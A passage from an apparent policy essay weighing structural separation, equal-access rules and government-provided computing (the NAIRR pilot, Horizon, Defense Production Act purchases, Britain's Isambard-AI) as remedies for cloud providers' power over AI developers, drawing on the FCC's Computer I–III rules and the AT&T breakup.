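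Designing chips and models together is a harder case. Google does both in one company, and a split would interrupt that work. But joint design does not always require common ownership. According to Ramzanali, Microsoft designed one of its AI chips in partnership with OpenAI, and Anthropic uses chips that Amazon designed. Both partnerships came with large investments, so they are weak evidence about what fully independent companies would do. Section 101 might forbid even a looser arrangement, since a chip designer needs to know what its partner plans to build, so an exception for technical cooperation would help.

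Yoo cites Lafontaine and Slade's (2007) survey of research, which found that vertical integration is efficient in most circumstances, for consumers as well as companies. That is a reasonable starting presumption, but the survey covered many industries and does not settle the case of three dominant clouds. Khan concedes that separation could reduce innovation by the platforms, but she expects it to increase innovation by the businesses that depend on them. She thinks outsiders are more likely to produce radical changes, though she says the balance varies by industry. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI developers while renting computing power from their competitors, so the present structure has not prevented innovation by outsiders. But both had cloud companies as investors, and other startups may not have had that help.

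### The case against both remedies

From the history of common carriage, Yoo derives five conditions under which it works best:

- The product is a commodity.
- The connections between it and related products are simple.
- The technology is uniform and stable.
- The network is already built.
- Demand for each company's output is steady.

Yoo applies these mainly to broadband and concludes that the modern internet is a poor candidate. The cloud is not a much better one. An hour on a given model of chip is fairly close to a commodity, but Amazon listed 356 cloud products in 2025 and Microsoft more than 300, so a regulator would have to decide when two customers were buying the same thing. When the FCC required AT&T to give rival long-distance companies equal access to local telephone lines, disputes arose over delays in connecting customers and even over how many digits callers had to dial.

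Controlling prices is even harder when quality varies. Studies of American cable television found that rate regulation lowered the price of basic service, but the number and quality of channels also changed, and the price adjusted for those changes rose. Regulated prices also depend on sales forecasts, which could be badly wrong in a market growing as fast as cloud computing.

Ramzanali limits his rules to IaaS and PaaS partly because he considers them the most commoditized parts of the cloud. Narechania and Sitaraman answer complaints about the speed of change by arguing that the AI industry's basic structure is fairly stable, even though its products are not. Yoo himself notes that common carriage has often applied to businesses without monopoly power, such as inns and taxis, and rooms differ from inn to inn. He also leaves open how much weight each condition should have.

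His conditions seem most useful for deciding how far the rules should extend. A regulator could enforce a ban on egress fees, or on using customers' private data to compete with them, without comparing products. A full duty of equal treatment would require such comparisons, so it would be easier to apply to standard chip rentals than to several hundred software tools.

Some critics think competition makes new rules unnecessary. High Scalability points to smaller providers such as Cloudflare and to the option of putting one's own servers in a rented data center. Discourse Magazine's *How To Promote Greater Competition for Cloud Computing* (2025) argues that governments should encourage investment and let providers differentiate their services, instead of limiting their growth.

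The recent arrival of specialist clouds supports this view, but market shares do not show whether the newcomers hold down prices. High Scalability concedes that the three largest companies have little incentive to lower costs. Competition probably helps AI developers choosing a cloud for new work more than it helps a company with ten years of software on one cloud. Competition is therefore a stronger argument against price control than against rules that make it easier to leave a cloud.

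The risk to investment is more serious. In Yoo's account, high prices during a shortage attract companies to build capacity, which then brings prices down. A regulator that holds prices down from the start can prolong the shortage. Sharing rules can also discourage building, because rivals can wait to see which investments succeed and then demand access to those, while the builder bears the losses on the rest. Neither problem matters much once a network is complete, but the cloud is far from complete. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of capital spending on AI, a rule that reduced this spending by only 5% would cut investment in data centers and chips by about $50 billion a year.

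Supporters answer that the present structure also discourages investment. Narechania and Sitaraman cite research on "kill zones", markets where venture capitalists will not fund startups because a dominant platform would probably crush them. This reply is reasonable for applications and models, but it does not show that regulation would not reduce spending on data centers.

The danger depends on the rule. A price cap directly reduces what a builder can earn. A duty of equal treatment lets the company choose its price but limits its freedom to charge some customers more than others. Yoo points out that such differences can help pay for expensive networks, because customers who care little about price cover more of the fixed cost and the others can still afford to buy. Under separation, a cloud company could no longer count on its own laboratory to fill a new data center, but long contracts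 with other customers can also secure that demand. Oracle and CoreWeave, for example, supply OpenAI with large amounts of computing power, though neither company owns OpenAI.

### What happened in the telephone industry

US telephone regulation is the closest test, because the FCC tried both separation and conduct rules on companies that supplied their own competitors. According to Khan, the FCC feared in 1971 that telephone companies would stifle the young data-processing industry, which needed their lines. It barred all but the smallest telephone companies from that business unless they used a subsidiary with its own accounts, staff and equipment. The rule, known as Computer I, soon proved hard to apply to services that both processed data and carried it.

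In Computer II (1980), the FCC drew a new distinction between basic service, which was plain transmission, and enhanced services such as voice mail and email. Only AT&T and GTE, which it considered dominant, still needed separate subsidiaries. Other telephone companies could run both businesses together if they also sold basic transmission by itself.

In Computer III (1986), the FCC replaced the separate-subsidiary requirement with conduct rules because it had concluded that separation was depriving the public of efficiency and innovation. Telephone companies could now offer computing services directly if they gave competitors equal access to parts of their networks and followed accounting rules meant to prevent one business from subsidizing the other. A federal appeals court struck down the change twice because the FCC had not adequately explained why it was retreating from stricter access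 requirements. An interim order meanwhile let the local telephone companies provide some computing services without a separate subsidiary.

Despite years of experience and full control of the industry, the FCC could not convince a court that conduct rules would prevent discrimination. Advocates of separation can fairly cite this, but the court faulted the FCC's explanation and did not find that the rules had failed in practice. Narechania and Sitaraman credit separation and nondiscrimination together for the growth of internet services, and the record does not show which mattered more. It does show that regulators can correct a badly drawn line, although the first correction took nine years.

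Computer II was also much milder than Section 101, because AT&T still owned its subsidiary. The government went further when it broke up AT&T in the 1980s. The Justice Department argued that banning discrimination would not be enough while the incentive to discriminate remained. Even so, the settlement also required the newly independent local companies to give all long-distance carriers equal access. A judge then supervised the arrangement for twelve years, ruling on requests to relax its limits. Separation is simpler to enforce than equal treatment, but the AT&T case suggests that it still needs supervision.

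A data-processing company in 1980 usually had one local telephone company to deal with, while an AI developer can choose among several clouds before it commits to one. That weakens the case for either remedy. But no regulator controls cloud prices, so conduct rules would lack the support that telephone price regulation gave them in Computer III.

Congress could also adopt a compromise modeled on the telephone rules, requiring a cloud company to put its AI laboratory in a separate subsidiary that buys computing power on published terms. This would settle whether Google's laboratory counts as a "user" under Section 102, and would give auditors a record of what the laboratory pays and how long it waits for chips. But the parent company would own both businesses, so it could still profit from a price squeeze.

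## Computing capacity provided by government

Access rules and separation both try to change how private cloud companies behave, while a public option would give their customers another supplier. A government cloud with no AI products of its own would have no reason to make a rival developer wait longer for chips. It might also hold down private prices without a regulator having to work out what an hour of computing costs to provide. If private clouds charge $4 for an hour on a chip and a public cloud charges $2.50, the private clouds must cut their price or lose customers.

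Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argue that even a cloud reserved for government work would increase competition, because agencies could do the work themselves when private offers were poor. They also want the government to develop AI models, which slightly weakens the case that a public cloud would be neutral, since it could favor the government's own laboratory.

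### Who owns the machines

Governments can provide computing power in three ways:

- The state owns the machines and its own employees run them.
- The state owns or pays for the machines and a contractor runs them, as at most US national laboratories.
- The state gives researchers credits to spend on private clouds.

Cloud credits help researchers, but the cloud company still owns the chips, sets the price and gains a user whose software fits its system. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites experts who warned in 2021 that a national program based on credits would entrench the hyperscalers. The government could direct credits to smaller cloud companies, which would spread the business but add no public capacity. Government-owned machines reduce dependence on the hyperscalers, even when a contractor runs them, as long as the contractor is not a hyperscaler.

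### The National AI Research Resource

The main US program, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), combines public computers with company donations. Congress ordered a study of the idea in 2020, and a task force with members from government, universities and private organizations delivered a plan in 2023. President Biden ordered a pilot that October, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, started it in January 2024.

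Researchers and educators based in the United States can apply to the NAIRR Pilot for computing by submitting a proposal of a few pages. Reviewers judge the proposals, and a committee matches successful projects to machines. Every organization that supplies computing, including each company, has a representative on that committee. In 2024 awards lasted twelve months, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). The pilot later added small awards with a decision within two weeks (*Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot*, 2025).

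*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas 2025) reports that the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025. Federal agencies supplied resources to 266 projects, and companies supplied them to 172, with some projects using both. These counts do not show whether agencies or companies supplied more computing power.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, added up the computing provided by the pilot's first federally funded awards in 2024. The total was about 3.2 septillion (3.2 × 10^24) calculations, excluding some hours that the pilot had not yet assigned to a machine. That was enough to train OpenAI's GPT-3.5 once but not enough to train GPT-4.

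Companies' donations to the pilot are large compared with the federal awards. NSF lists $20 million of credits for Microsoft's cloud and $24 million of time on Nvidia's. Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, gave one million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, those hours amount to about 3.6 septillion calculations, roughly as many as all the federal awards that CSET counted. This reliance on company donations supports Sitaraman and Pascal's description of the pilot as "not truly public".

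CSET also estimated the combined peak speed of the pilot's first federal machines at 3.77 exaFLOPS, where one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. That is about the speed of 5,000 H100 chips together. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, supplied 87.5% of this capacity and was due to retire in October 2024.

NSF is paying for a much faster replacement. The Daily Texan (2026) reports that the agency plans to spend nearly half a billion dollars on Horizon, a machine at the University of Texas that should be the largest academic supercomputer in the country. NSF expects the facility that houses Horizon to be a key element of a future NAIRR. Horizon is designed to have about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100.

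Commercial developers build on a much larger scale than governments. Crusoe built a data center complex for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, with eight buildings designed to hold up to 50,000 Blackwell chips each.

| System | Approximate peak speed, in exaFLOPS |
|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot's first federal machines, 2024 | 3.8 |
| The same machines without Summit | 0.5 |
| Horizon, as designed | 10 |
| OpenAI's Abilene complex, as designed | 1,000 |

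At full speed, the Abilene complex could do all the work in the pilot's early federal awards in less than an hour.

In September 2026 NSF announced an operations center to turn the NAIRR pilot into a lasting program. By then NAIRR had served about 900 research teams and educators (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the operations center with $35 million over five years. The center will coordinate suppliers, build a web portal, and train and support users, but its tasks do not include buying chips. NSF has also started a separate $100 million program for regional computing hubs, initially ten (Bennet 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

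NAIRR has a weaker legal basis than its new status suggests. The CREATE AI Act, which would authorize it and allow a mix of public and private computing, was still pending in March 2026, according to Ramzanali. Without such a law, NAIRR depends on NSF's general budget and on contributions that companies can stop making.

### Plans for a larger public cloud

*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposes a way to start building a public cloud without waiting for Congress to fund a new program. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president buy goods that are essential to national defense and put government orders ahead of everyone else's. Dodge argues that AI chips qualify because the act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, which covers computer systems.

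To buy the chips, the president would have to find that they are essential to defense, that the market would not otherwise supply enough, and that the purchase is the most practical solution. Purchases above $50 million normally need congressional approval. The president can waive both the findings and the approval by declaring that a shortage would severely harm national defense, and Dodge notes that presidents often do.

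Money is the bigger constraint, because the act's fund can hold no more than $750 million, apart from the current year's appropriation. At $30,000 for an H100, the highest price Dodge gives, the whole fund would buy 25,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity, staff or the fund's other uses. Dodge wants Congress to raise the limit, so the plan would soon need congressional action after all.

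Dodge concedes that letting the government buy ahead of other customers could displace important private uses in the short term. The displaced buyers might include the small cloud providers and startups that a public option is meant to help. The legal argument also seems stronger for a cloud that serves defense agencies than for one that rents chips to startups.

Ramzanali proposed in March 2026 that federal, state or local governments buy data centers if AI investment collapses, which would avoid competing for scarce chips. Some smaller cloud companies and the financing vehicles that own data centers could go bankrupt in a collapse, and their data centers could then be bought cheaply, perhaps at court-ordered auctions. Congress could authorize the contractors that already run federal supercomputers to buy the data centers, and the public cloud could be run through NAIRR. Ramzanali warns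 public bidders not to drive up the price.

The timing of this plan is awkward. After a crash, computing power would be cheap everywhere, so customers would have the least need for a public supplier, and the chips might be out of date by the time demand recovered. The buildings and their electricity connections would last much longer and may be the best reason to buy. A public purchase would also stop the hyperscalers from buying their failed competitors' data centers at a discount.

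### Public machines that businesses can use

In 2025, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published a survey of public AI programs in nine countries. Britain's AI Research Resource is closer to a public option than NAIRR because it is open to companies. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and a peak speed of about 5.4 exaFLOPS. The government paid for it and the university runs it.

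UKRI, the public body that funds British research, offers up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months to registered businesses of any size, charities and research organizations. It also accepted applications until January 2026 for larger awards, which gave businesses 50,000 to 150,000 chip-hours over six months. The largest award equals about 34 chips running continuously for six months, which is useful to a startup adapting an existing model but far too little to train a leading one.

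Early work on Isambard-AI has included reading medical scans and searching for new materials. These projects do not show whether the program has changed what British companies pay for cloud computing. The competition authority finished its cloud investigation in the month Isambard-AI officially opened, so it was too early to detect any effect.

Some US states also have programs. New York's Empire AI consortium runs shared computers for the state's research universities, and a 2025 California law created a group to plan a public cloud called CalCompute.

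### Objections from inside the industry

The sharpest criticism is *A critique of the call for public AI*, in which Lockwood, an engineer in the AI infrastructure business who once worked for a government contractor, answers Sitaraman and Pascal almost line by line. His main objection is about staff. Sitaraman and Pascal expect people who believe in the mission to work for less than consulting firms charge, and to help agencies judge what private companies offer them. Lockwood replies that affordable AI experts do not exist, because the government would have to pay them more than the president earns. He adds that the best would still dislike working in a slow bureaucracy.

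He also asks what would happen to a public data center if Congress failed to pass a budget, since idle chips lose money every day. He doubts that government supercomputers are reliable enough to train a very large model from start to finish.

These objections are strong against a government laboratory that tries to match OpenAI, but weaker against a public computing center. Lockwood praises the Energy Department and NSF for building national supercomputers through contractors, and he recalls that his employer kept paying him when the government ran out of money. Contractors can also pay more than the civil service. His critique is therefore partly an argument for state-owned machines that contractors run. A contractor would still have to design the center to handle long AI training runs reliably.

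### Slow purchases and aging chips

NSF made the award for Horizon's facility in July 2024 and expected the facility to begin operating in fiscal 2027, according to Antypas. Nvidia can release a new generation of chips in that time. Dodge notes that the Defense Production Act lets the government bypass ordinary procurement rules, but this would not speed up the construction of buildings or power lines.

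Aging hardware is a harder problem. Summit opened in 2018 and still supplied most of the NAIRR pilot's federal computing power six years later. Old chips are good enough for teaching and small experiments, but a commercial developer will not leave a private cloud for them. A public cloud would have to replace part of its hardware every year, which requires a steady budget. NSF funded Horizon as a single large project, and with that kind of funding the whole machine ages at once.

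### Who decides, and who makes the chips

A government that owns computing power can decide who gets it. In 2024 the NAIRR pilot's focus areas included AI safety and climate research. By 2026 NSF was presenting the program as part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Bruch quotes a leader of the operations center on how the program fits with the White House's Genesis Mission for scientific research. Priorities change with the administration, although there is no sign here that anyone lost access for political reasons. Outside reviewers provide some protection, and an open access duty on the public cloud itself would provide more, at least for paying customers.

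Some companies that donated computing to the pilot set their own terms for access. Anthropic originally donated access to its Claude model for ten researchers working on climate change. Companies are entitled to choose what they give away, but researchers cannot rely on such gifts as they could on a public service.

Lockwood also observes that chip designers all depend on one manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC. Public ownership would not change this. Isambard-AI in Britain and Horizon in the United States both use Nvidia chips made by TSMC, so they depend on the same suppliers as the hyperscalers. A public buyer can at least spread its orders among designers. The NAIRR pilot includes machines from three smaller chip companies, Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, which let researchers test alternatives to Nvidia.

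### Whether research access can restrain the cloud companies

Government-provided research access cannot limit the hyperscalers' power over commercial developers at its present scale. Developers who are overcharged would need to be able to switch to a government-run cloud, but NAIRR has mainly served universities. NSF says the next phase will create ways for startups and small businesses to take part, which would help only if there were enough chips for them.

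A public cloud with no free chips puts little pressure on private prices. If it charges $2.50 an hour, the customers who got in save money, but everyone else still pays the private price of $4. To hold down private prices, it needs spare capacity or the ability to add capacity quickly, and taxpayers would have to pay for chips that sometimes sit idle.

Ramzanali puts the five largest companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at about $700 billion. A public cloud that spent 1% as much would cost $7 billion a year, about 15 times the entire budget for Horizon's facility. That might be enough to be useful to startups, which often need tens or hundreds of chips, but it would not give OpenAI or Anthropic a realistic alternative to Microsoft or Amazon.

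The effect Sitaraman and Pascal expect on the government's own bills is more plausible because it does not depend on private customers getting access.

A small public cloud that published its costs could also help a regulator judge whether a hyperscaler's discount to its AI partner reflected real savings. The regulator would need to adjust the comparison, because a public cloud pays no income tax and can borrow more cheaply. In the 1930s, supporters of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, similarly wanted its rates to be a yardstick for judging private power companies.
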